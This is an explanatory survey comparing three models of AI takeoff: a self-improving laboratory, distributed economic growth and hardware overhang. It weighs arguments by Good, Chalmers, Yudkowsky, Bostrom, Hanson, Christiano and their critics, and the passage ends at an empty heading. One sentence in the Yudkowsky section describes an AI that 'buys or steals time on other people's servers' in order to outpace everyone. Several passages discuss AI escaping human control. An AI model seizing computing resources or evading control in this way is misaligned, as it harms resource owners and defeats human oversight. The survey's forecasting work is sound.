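# Three models of the technological singularity compared: intelligence explosion, distributed or gradual growth, and hardware overhang

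## What the three models claim and where they differ

The technological singularity is a supposed transition in which artificial intelligence passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, together with whatever follows. Superintelligence means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field, so a program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else doesn't qualify. Takeoff is the period from rough human parity to superintelligence. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2010) traces the word "singularity" to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The writer Vernor Vinge established the term in a 1993 essay.

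The three models differ on how takeoff would happen. In an intelligence explosion, a single system or laboratory improves itself in an accelerating loop. In distributed or gradual growth, many people, firms and machines improve together, and none gets far ahead of the rest. In a hardware overhang, a late software discovery suddenly makes use of computers that already exist.

### Compute, efficiency and explosion

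AI developers use compute, or computing power, for training, inference and experiments. In training, a computer runs a model on a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training a leading model is a huge one-time expense, but its owner can then run as many copies as the available chips can hold.

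Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If a new method matches last year's score with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the term for the compute itself, but its figures still apply. It estimates that each year computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware about 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", warning that each factor is uncertain and that the errors multiply. The three accounts of takeoff emphasise different factors. A self-improving laboratory would mainly raise algorithmic efficiency, an overhang depends on the hardware already built, and a gradualist expects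 all the factors to remain important.

"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings in this literature. The strict one is a finite-time singularity, meaning growth whose equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose that AI ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to twenty-four months, so the equation runs through infinitely many doublings in two years. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, however short its doubling time. Sandberg writes the general form as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is its rate of growth, and g and φ are constants. Growth is exponential when φ is 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when φ is above 1 (the doubling example has φ = 2). No physical quantity becomes infinite, and Sandberg reads the infinity as a sign that the model has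 left the range where it applies, as physicists do with singularities in theories of gravity.

This report uses "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) defines as an AI-driven acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". It uses "finite-time singularity" for the strict mathematical sense, in which growth has a vertical asymptote. If AI systems did five years of research in six months, that would matter enormously with or without an asymptote. The strict sense also excludes too much, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The paper shows that a true asymptote requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. "Self-sustaining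 acceleration" means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. An explosion might be self-sustaining for a while and then stall, or it might need new chips throughout.

### The three accounts

The statistician I. J. Good sketched the explosion account in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In this account, AI systems do the AI research that drives progress. Software allows this to happen quickly because an improved system can start work on its successor almost at once, while a new generation of chips takes years of manufacturing and construction. The pace depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries. This is measured by the returns to research effort, r, and if r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates.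 Experiments also limit the pace because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, even a digital researcher working at superhuman speed has to run larger and larger tests and wait for the results. The likely winner is the laboratory that automates its research first, since a lead of a few months could be worth years of progress once AI systems are improving their successors. Warning signs would appear mostly inside that laboratory, as AI systems took over a rising share of its research, and outsiders might learn of them late if the company kept its best systems to itself.

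In the distributed or gradualist model, the singularity comes about through ordinary economic growth. Many groups invent, sell, copy and build on one another's work, and AI systems take over more and more of the tasks. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano are its best-known defenders, though they disagree about how fast the final stage would be. Genewein and colleagues describe a version in which AI agents specialise, trade and delegate to each other, so that superintelligence is a property of the network rather than of any single agent. The slowest necessary input limits the pace, which could be capital, energy, factories, coordination between the parts, or firms' willingness to change how they work. No group gets far ahead, because the others can buy or imitate what the leaders have. There would be plenty of public warning, since AI well short of superintelligence would already be affecting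 prices, wages and output.

Hardware overhang is existing computing hardware that could run many AI systems, or much stronger ones, once somebody finds the right software. Suppose the world's data centres could run a million copies of a human-level AI, but nobody yet knew how to write the program. Whoever wrote it could start many copies, or fewer copies at much higher speed, without waiting for new chip factories. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out the argument. The leap is limited by the amount of existing hardware and the share of it that one actor can buy, rent or seize. After that, growth falls back to the rate at which people build chips. The discoverer takes the lead only if they have the hardware or can get access to it before the idea spreads. People could count the chips years ahead, but they might have no warning of when the discovery would come. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*,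 a post from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, uses the simulation of a whole human brain as its example. Being 99 percent of the way to a working simulation would presumably produce far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

Arguments about takeoff often conflate speed, continuity and concentration. Speed is how long the transition to superintelligence takes. Continuity is whether progress follows a trend that people could have extrapolated or includes a discontinuity, a jump equal to many years of earlier progress. Concentration is how few actors hold the strongest systems.

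| Account | Speed | Continuity | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in one laboratory | Years of AI progress in months or less, once AI does the research | Can steepen smoothly; a jump is possible but not required | High, because the leader's gains widen its lead |
| Distributed or gradualist | From decades down to months, depending on the version | Smooth in the gradualist version; open in the merely distributed one | Low in the distributed version; open in the merely gradualist one |
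| Hardware overhang | Very fast until the existing hardware is in use, then the pace of chip building | A jump, if the last software step brings a large gain | High if one actor holds both the idea and the hardware; otherwise low |

Writers most often confuse speed with continuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* aims to distinguish fast but continuous progress from progress that jumps. The doubling example above is fast but continuous, because every step follows from a smooth equation that an observer could have used to predict it. Progress can also jump without staying fast. A discovery could advance AI by ten years' worth of progress in a week, with no further progress for the next decade. The usual labels add to the confusion. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out that Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends in hyperbolic growth, the kind whose equation runs to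 infinity. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* begins by noting that people who argue for a fast or slow takeoff often mean something else when pressed for a definition.

"Distributed" and "gradual" are different claims, although the same people tend to hold both. The first is about how many actors take part, and the second is about how suddenly AI improves. If a university group published a short algorithm that made existing models far stronger, and a hundred companies with their own data centres ran it the same month, the takeoff would be sudden and widely shared. If progress stayed on trend, but each new model cost so much to train that competitors dropped out until one company remained, the takeoff would be gradual and end in a monopoly. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, has a row that combines no discontinuity in development with one project massively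 ahead, listed under the name of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The wiki notes that the row needs splitting because Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind, so it shows that someone sorting these views needed the combination, but it is a poor guide to what he believes.

Some of the reasons to expect concentration do not depend on speed. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists high fixed costs, secrecy, and large gains from adding hardware, which favour the leader, and easy imitation and trade in code, which favour everyone else. Faster progress also helps the leader, because rivals and governments have less time to react, but it does not guarantee a lasting lead. If all the leading laboratories accelerated by the same factor, a runner-up two months behind at the old pace would still have the same amount of progress to make up, but would make it in less time. A short lead becomes a lasting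 one when the leader can accelerate and keep others from doing so.

Who agrees with whom depends on how an intelligence explosion is defined. The same post classes Hanson as not expecting one, although it also says he expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Its definition is close to the strict one, which requires progress to become nearly vertical over a large range, and a steady doubling time doesn't produce that, however short it is. But an economy that doubled every month would grow as much, proportionally, in that month as the industrial economy did in 6.3 years, which by Sandberg's account was Hanson's figure for its doubling time. If AI progress kept pace, Hanson's future would include an intelligence explosion in the looser sense. Part of his dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main modern advocate of an explosion in a single laboratory, is therefore about concentration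 and jumps more than speed.

### How the accounts combine

The three models can be combined. A hardware overhang could speed up a self-improving laboratory if its AI researchers find a better algorithm, which lets existing chips run more AI researchers, who then find the next one. Growth could also start out distributed and become concentrated, with dozens of firms improving side by side for years until one of them automates research and pulls ahead. An intelligence explosion could itself be distributed, if AI systems speed up research everywhere and the results circulate. Christiano, who rejects the idea of a lone winner, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, according to AISafety.info.

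In the model from *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a hardware overhang alone is not enough to cause a discontinuity, according to a clarification in the paper's comments. If software improves in small steps, developers use up the spare hardware gradually, and progress stays smooth. A jump occurs only when a single advance suddenly unlocks much of that hardware, and the overhang then multiplies the advance's effect. So the amount of idle or badly used computing power cannot by itself show that a leap is coming. One also has to know how large the last software steps will be, which is much harder to measure.

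Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions driven by feedback loops in software, in chip technology and in chip production. An explosion that runs on software alone could stay inside one company. One that needs better chips, and more of them, also involves chip designers, factories and power plants, which makes it much more like the distributed model.

### Other ways of dividing the subject

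The labels "explosion", "distributed growth" and "overhang" group arguments by what drives the change. This classification is not standard, and other writers have divided the subject differently.

In a 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity. The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, and in its strong form that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future strange, and in its strong form that nobody can predict anything beyond that point. The intelligence explosion school holds that smarter minds will build still smarter minds, and in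 its strong form that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium. Yudkowsky argued that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the steady historical improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of superhuman AI to the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools, because it assumes that the future stays predictable and that superhuman researchers don't change the rate of progress. His list omits hardware overhang, and the event horizon school concerns what people can foresee and doesn't propose a mechanism.

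Sandberg's survey collected nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, self-improving technology, a phase transition in social organisation, a crisis brought on by complexity, and the point at which accelerating growth begins to slow. He found three main clusters, nearly the same as Yudkowsky's: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He also treated concentration and speed as separate from each other and from the choice of meaning, which is more useful for comparing takeoffs. A singularity could be local, in one entity or small group, or global, across the whole economy, and it could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. He remarked on a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, a gap that researchers have since worked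 to fill.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish four technical pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: more compute and data, a shift to new algorithms, collectives of many AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up its own research. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adopts this list and presents it as the consensus of the literature, which overstates the agreement given how differently Yudkowsky and Sandberg divided the field. Genewein and colleagues stress that the pathways can run in parallel and reinforce each other. They also define superintelligence more strictly than most. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, whereas the usual definition requires it only to outperform the best individuals. A takeoff therefore takes longer by their definition, even if the underlying events are the same.

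Recursive improvement matches the intelligence explosion model, and agent collectives are one form of the distributed model. Hardware overhang has no pathway of its own in this scheme. It would combine two others, with a new algorithm arriving after years of scaling have already filled data centres with hardware.

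## The argument that one self-improving system pulls ahead

### Good's paragraph

The explosion account began with a single paragraph by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spelled out, his argument runs like this:

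1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each of those machines could do the same in turn.
5. So machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe, because a machine that designs machines better than people do should be able to improve on the one people built. Step 4 is less certain. Each improvement could be smaller than the one before, or take longer, and Good gave no estimate of either. He did answer two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent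 for double the cost. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good pointed out that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

He also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often leave out that condition.

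### Whether each gain pays for the next

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument with explicit premises. He separated the step from human-level AI to something smarter than any human from the further step to superintelligence. For the first step he relied on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but brain simulation is not obviously so, because simulating a brain more faithfully does not make it smarter. For the second step he used Good's chain, in which each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio.

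The argument holds only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and thought it the most promising place to attack the argument. If every system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started.

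Chalmers expected the gains to hold up. He argued that small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects, and gave the example of Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of improvements. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example is about design ability and not intelligence. Chalmers had partly anticipated the second objection. He showed that the argument also works for any ability that improves the making of systems with that same ability, such as programming,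 as long as other abilities rise along with it. But the early computers couldn't design anything, so Turing's case doesn't support that version either.

Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker than it looks. He used "soon after" to mean within decades, and he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build the next system. A reader could accept all his premises and still expect no intelligence explosion, even in the looser sense.

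In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on getting bigger, faster or better designed. He again used the comparison with nuclear fission, this time with figures for the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its growth depended on k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It took that long because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k was only 0.9946, too low for the reaction to sustain itself. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per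 cycle can therefore give growth more than a thousand times faster when the cycle is short.

Yudkowsky then described three possible worlds. If k is below 1, AI fizzles. This could happen if performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of work would then produce six units of improvement (in base-10 logarithms), and reinvesting those six would add only a few millionths of a unit. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a growing world economy, a view he attributed to Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the cycle is short, one AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, and becomes far more capable before anyone could build a chip factory.

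Yudkowsky turned to human evolution for evidence that returns are high. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to have become exponentially harder for natural selection. Humans also achieved everything from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It measures how hard brains were for natural selection to improve, which may be a poor guide to how hard software is for engineers to improve. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

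Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expressed the same question as a ratio, which Thorstad sets out in order to criticise it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and does all its own design work, with an effort equal to its intelligence. The table shows its rate of improvement, in units per year, as its intelligence grows.

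| If recalcitrance | At ability 1 | At ability 2 | At ability 4 | At ability 8 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion to ability | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | hyperbolic |
| stays constant | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | exponential |
| rises in proportion to ability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | linear |

The machine applies equal effort in every row, so the outcome depends on recalcitrance. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls, because computing ability had been doubling about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which is possible only if each unit of improvement takes less effort than the last. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Those figures fit a case in which outside designers keep working at the rate that produced the eighteen-month doubling, while the machine starts out as their equal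 and adds effort in proportion to its own ability.

### Why one project would win

Good's chain of machines designing better machines doesn't require them all to come from one laboratory, so the claim that one system will pull ahead needs further support. Its proponents start from the short cycle that Yudkowsky described. A project that improves its software can go through many rounds of improvement while its rivals wait for hardware.

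Copying increases the leader's advantage. Once a laboratory has an AI researcher as good as its best people, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI has the computing power to generate each day by 500,000, which is about the average number that AI systems used in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Chan and his co-authors allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

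Secrecy helps too, since a rival can't imitate a method it has never seen.

Finally, a lead can compound. If two projects follow Bostrom's curve exactly, but the second starts three months later, the first has already improved by a factor of about 1.3 when the second begins. By the time the first has improved a thousandfold, the second has improved only eightfold, though it is still just three months behind. Bostrom concluded that if takeoff lasted days, months or even a few years, a single project would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

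The outcome of this example also depends heavily on the growth curve. If both projects grew at the same steady exponential rate, the ratio between them would never change. The example also assumes that the second project learns nothing from the first, whereas real laboratories lose staff to each other and study each other's products. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this point at length. Chan and colleagues take a middle position. They think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but also that the spread of technology could help keep any one actor in check. Chalmers noticed another way a single winner might fail to emerge. If the first AI smarter than humans badly wants to create still smarter ones, it may be impossible to stop, but if others like it already exist, they may be able to hold it back.

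### From a program to a laboratory

Good and Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a machine that works on itself. In the current version of the argument, the self-improver is usually a company whose AI systems do the jobs of its researchers. The systems only have to propose changes, run experiments and train the next model, as AI researchers already do. No program has to understand and rewrite its own code all at once.

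Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Similar loops have long existed, since better chips run better software for designing chips. But chip design software speeds up only some of the engineers' tasks, while an AI researcher could eventually take over all of them. With full automation, even today's rate of efficiency improvement would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow by that much.

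The strongest claim is that this could happen through software alone, with no additional chips. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper for this claim, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper. A software advance that halves the computing power an AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Whether the next advance comes sooner depends on r, the returns to research effort. The software-only case matters to whether there is a single winner because such an explosion could stay inside one company.

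### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions, the most familiar of which is diminishing returns. Fields such as drug development and farming have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Additional researchers may also duplicate each other's work, which is a real concern with millions of copies of one system. They think the evidence on r suggests that growth in the workforce would outweigh these effects, but they describe that evidence as limited and dependent on simplified models.

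A shortage of compute or data could also slow the loop. Researchers need scarce chips to test new methods. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at large scale, compute matters much less. Nobody has yet settled which is true. The supply of text on the internet will soon grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research has some of this quick feedback, but biology has much less, so the loop might run fast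 in AI research while the resulting systems' knowledge of medicine improved slowly.

Some tasks may be hard to automate, and the people doing them would then hold up everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but it covers both hardware and software research, so it gives the software-only case little direct support. They also say that nobody has good data on which tasks would be hard to automate.

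Other processes take time, and the longest is probably the training run, which can last three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run, a laboratory could produce at most four generations a year, however many researchers it had. Progress would then speed up only if each generation were a larger step than the last. Laboratories can shorten the training or improve a model after its main training, but it is unclear how much either method can speed up progress.

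Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than saying one is likely. They also judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Several of the authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so they know AI development from the inside, but their employers also have a stake in how powerful the technology looks.

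### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the singularity hypothesis. He takes it to mean that growth would keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a large claim needs unusually strong evidence because rapid growth usually flattens out. World population, for example, grew so quickly for a time that a model published in 1960 projected it to reach infinity by 2026.

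His main reason for expecting AI to flatten out is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty is in the subject rather than the researchers. He is probably right about that, but his figures give the output of a fixed amount of research effort, and in an intelligence explosion the effort grows. If the number of researchers grows fast enough, progress can speed up even while each one achieves less.

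Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. This is a serious problem for growth without limit, but AI research that ran ten times faster would do a year's work in about five weeks, which counts as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense. Thorstad also argues from physical limits, since transistors only ten times the width of an atom can't shrink much further. Any growth must end somewhere, but it could end well above human ability.

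His strongest criticism is of Bostrom's reading of computer history. He points out that research effort was not constant, because keeping up the doubling of chip capacity took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. He infers that recalcitrance rose. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of capacity. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies capacity about three million times. If effort rose eighteenfold, the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000, which is not far from what Bostrom assumed.

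Thorstad therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence does not grow in step with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in both games, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. This objection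 doesn't apply to weather prediction, however, and Thorstad can fairly ask defenders of the explosion which scale they mean and why research ability should follow it.

### Naam's objection from complexity

The writer Ramez Naam made a sharper version of the argument from difficulty in two blog posts, which the essayist Gwern quotes and answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam claims that as minds become more intelligent, the difficulty of designing them grows faster than their ability to design. Many computing problems become enormously harder as they grow. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

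Naam's follow-up post gives a clearer example. Suppose a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of creating a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If each mind puts in effort proportional to its own intelligence, the next minds reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and no later mind passes 4. Naam's reader Paul Baumbart tried various forms of rising difficulty in a spreadsheet, and intelligence levelled off in nearly all of them.

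Gwern first objects that the 70 percent figure can't be right as it stands, because an AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 percent as intelligent. He also argues that results from complexity theory usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and that engineers do well with approximations. One of Naam's examples of exponential difficulty is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Yet programmers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 percent of the best possible. Small advantages can also have large effects when they accumulate. Based on their ratings in 2016, the chess program Komodo would be expected to score about 94 percent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but to win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

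His most important reply is that Naam assumes fixed resources. With more computing power, progress no longer levels off, though each doubling of intelligence takes more effort than the last. In Naam's example, each generation needs four times the effort of the one before to keep doubling. Each mind is twice as able as its predecessor, which supplies a factor of two, so the number of copies at work must also double. If those copies need new chips, progress is limited by how fast chip factories can be built, and the sudden leap that Naam was arguing against does not occur. A leap would require the software to become twice as efficient with every generation, so that existing chips could run the additional copies.

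## The argument that progress is spread over many people, firms and machines

A laboratory that needs more chips to speed up its research has to get them from other companies. Defenders of the distributed model think progress in AI will keep depending on outsiders in this way. Some base their argument on how economies normally grow. Others expect people and machines to become more capable together, or general ability to come from many specialised AI systems that share the work.

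### Hanson's case from ordinary innovation

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind. Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are all useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

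The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computer tools to build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway.

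Engelbart's computers only assisted his researchers, whereas a modern AI laboratory hopes to automate its own. If it could run millions of AI researchers, it might produce thousands of small insights without outside help. It would still lack the experience of outside users. That experience probably matters more for hospital software than for a method of training AI models, which the laboratory can test itself.

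Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart missed what was new about AI. People have improved their tools and their science, but the human brain that makes these improvements has hardly changed. He compared this to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the $500, his income rises to $100,500 and stays there, but if he reinvests each payment, his savings grow exponentially. An AI that redesigned itself would be like the man who reinvests, because each improvement would make it better at redesigning itself.

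Hanson replied that ordinary economies also reinvest their gains. Better transport lets more people trade with each other, so more of them can specialise, and some specialise in improving transport. He added that people make the easiest improvements first, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would not necessarily find the right changes to make. Both men accepted that growth can feed on itself, but Yudkowsky described this happening inside one machine, whereas Hanson's transport example involves the whole economy and has no single owner.

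Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement over Hanson's list of conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if past success makes further success easier. It narrows if competitors buy from each other, share standards or can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added another condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this speed explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

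In a later post, *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalled Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that a few giant firms would then run everything. The failure of that prediction is a fair warning against assuming that large firms always absorb small ones. But the comparison is limited because AI could replace its developer's own research staff, which no nineteenth-century monopolist's product could do.

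### Christiano's test

Christiano's argument, from a February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, depends less on trade. He argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. He concluded that AI will already have transformed the world by the time superintelligence is close. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

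People who expect a jump often point out that humans are only modestly different from chimpanzees but vastly more powerful. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every AI system useful, including weak ones. This answers the chimpanzee example well, but it does not rule out a system like the brain simulation described earlier, which might do very little until it was nearly complete.

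Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in the world economy. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past output for a doubling with no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found one possible case, around the beginning of agriculture, for which records are sparse.

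*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, objects that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on output until it was about to transform the economy. A reply, evidently by Christiano, gives an example that assumes AI can replace people at everything, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. In the four years before AI output equals human output, it grows from almost nothing to one unit. With a little growth in human output as well, the total more than doubles, to two units. A year later AI produces three units and people still produce one, so the total has doubled again, to four. The takeoff counts as slow because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one.

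The same calculation gives different answers for other rates of growth. The table assumes that human output grows 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
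| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth a year. AI output grows smoothly in every row, including the two fast ones, so Christiano's test measures speed and cannot detect a discontinuity. It also doesn't measure concentration, since one company or thousands could own the AI output.

If people and AI systems are more productive together than apart, output starts rising earlier and the takeoff is more likely to count as slow. One commenter who expected a fast takeoff thought this effect would be negligible, but said they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about that. Shortages of computers and researchers duplicating each other's work would also slow progress. But companies might put much of their AI labour into AI research, which could raise AI's growth rate while AI was still a small part of the economy.

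The reply also puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 percent, up from its author's earlier estimate of 30 percent. Nearly all of that probability was in scenarios close to the dividing line, and the estimated chance of a sudden leap had fallen below 10 percent. The author expected the takeoff to count as fast under some ways of valuing AI research and slow under others. If so, two economists could watch the same events and disagree about the test's result, which makes it a poor way to settle the argument between Christiano and his critics.

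### People and machines combined

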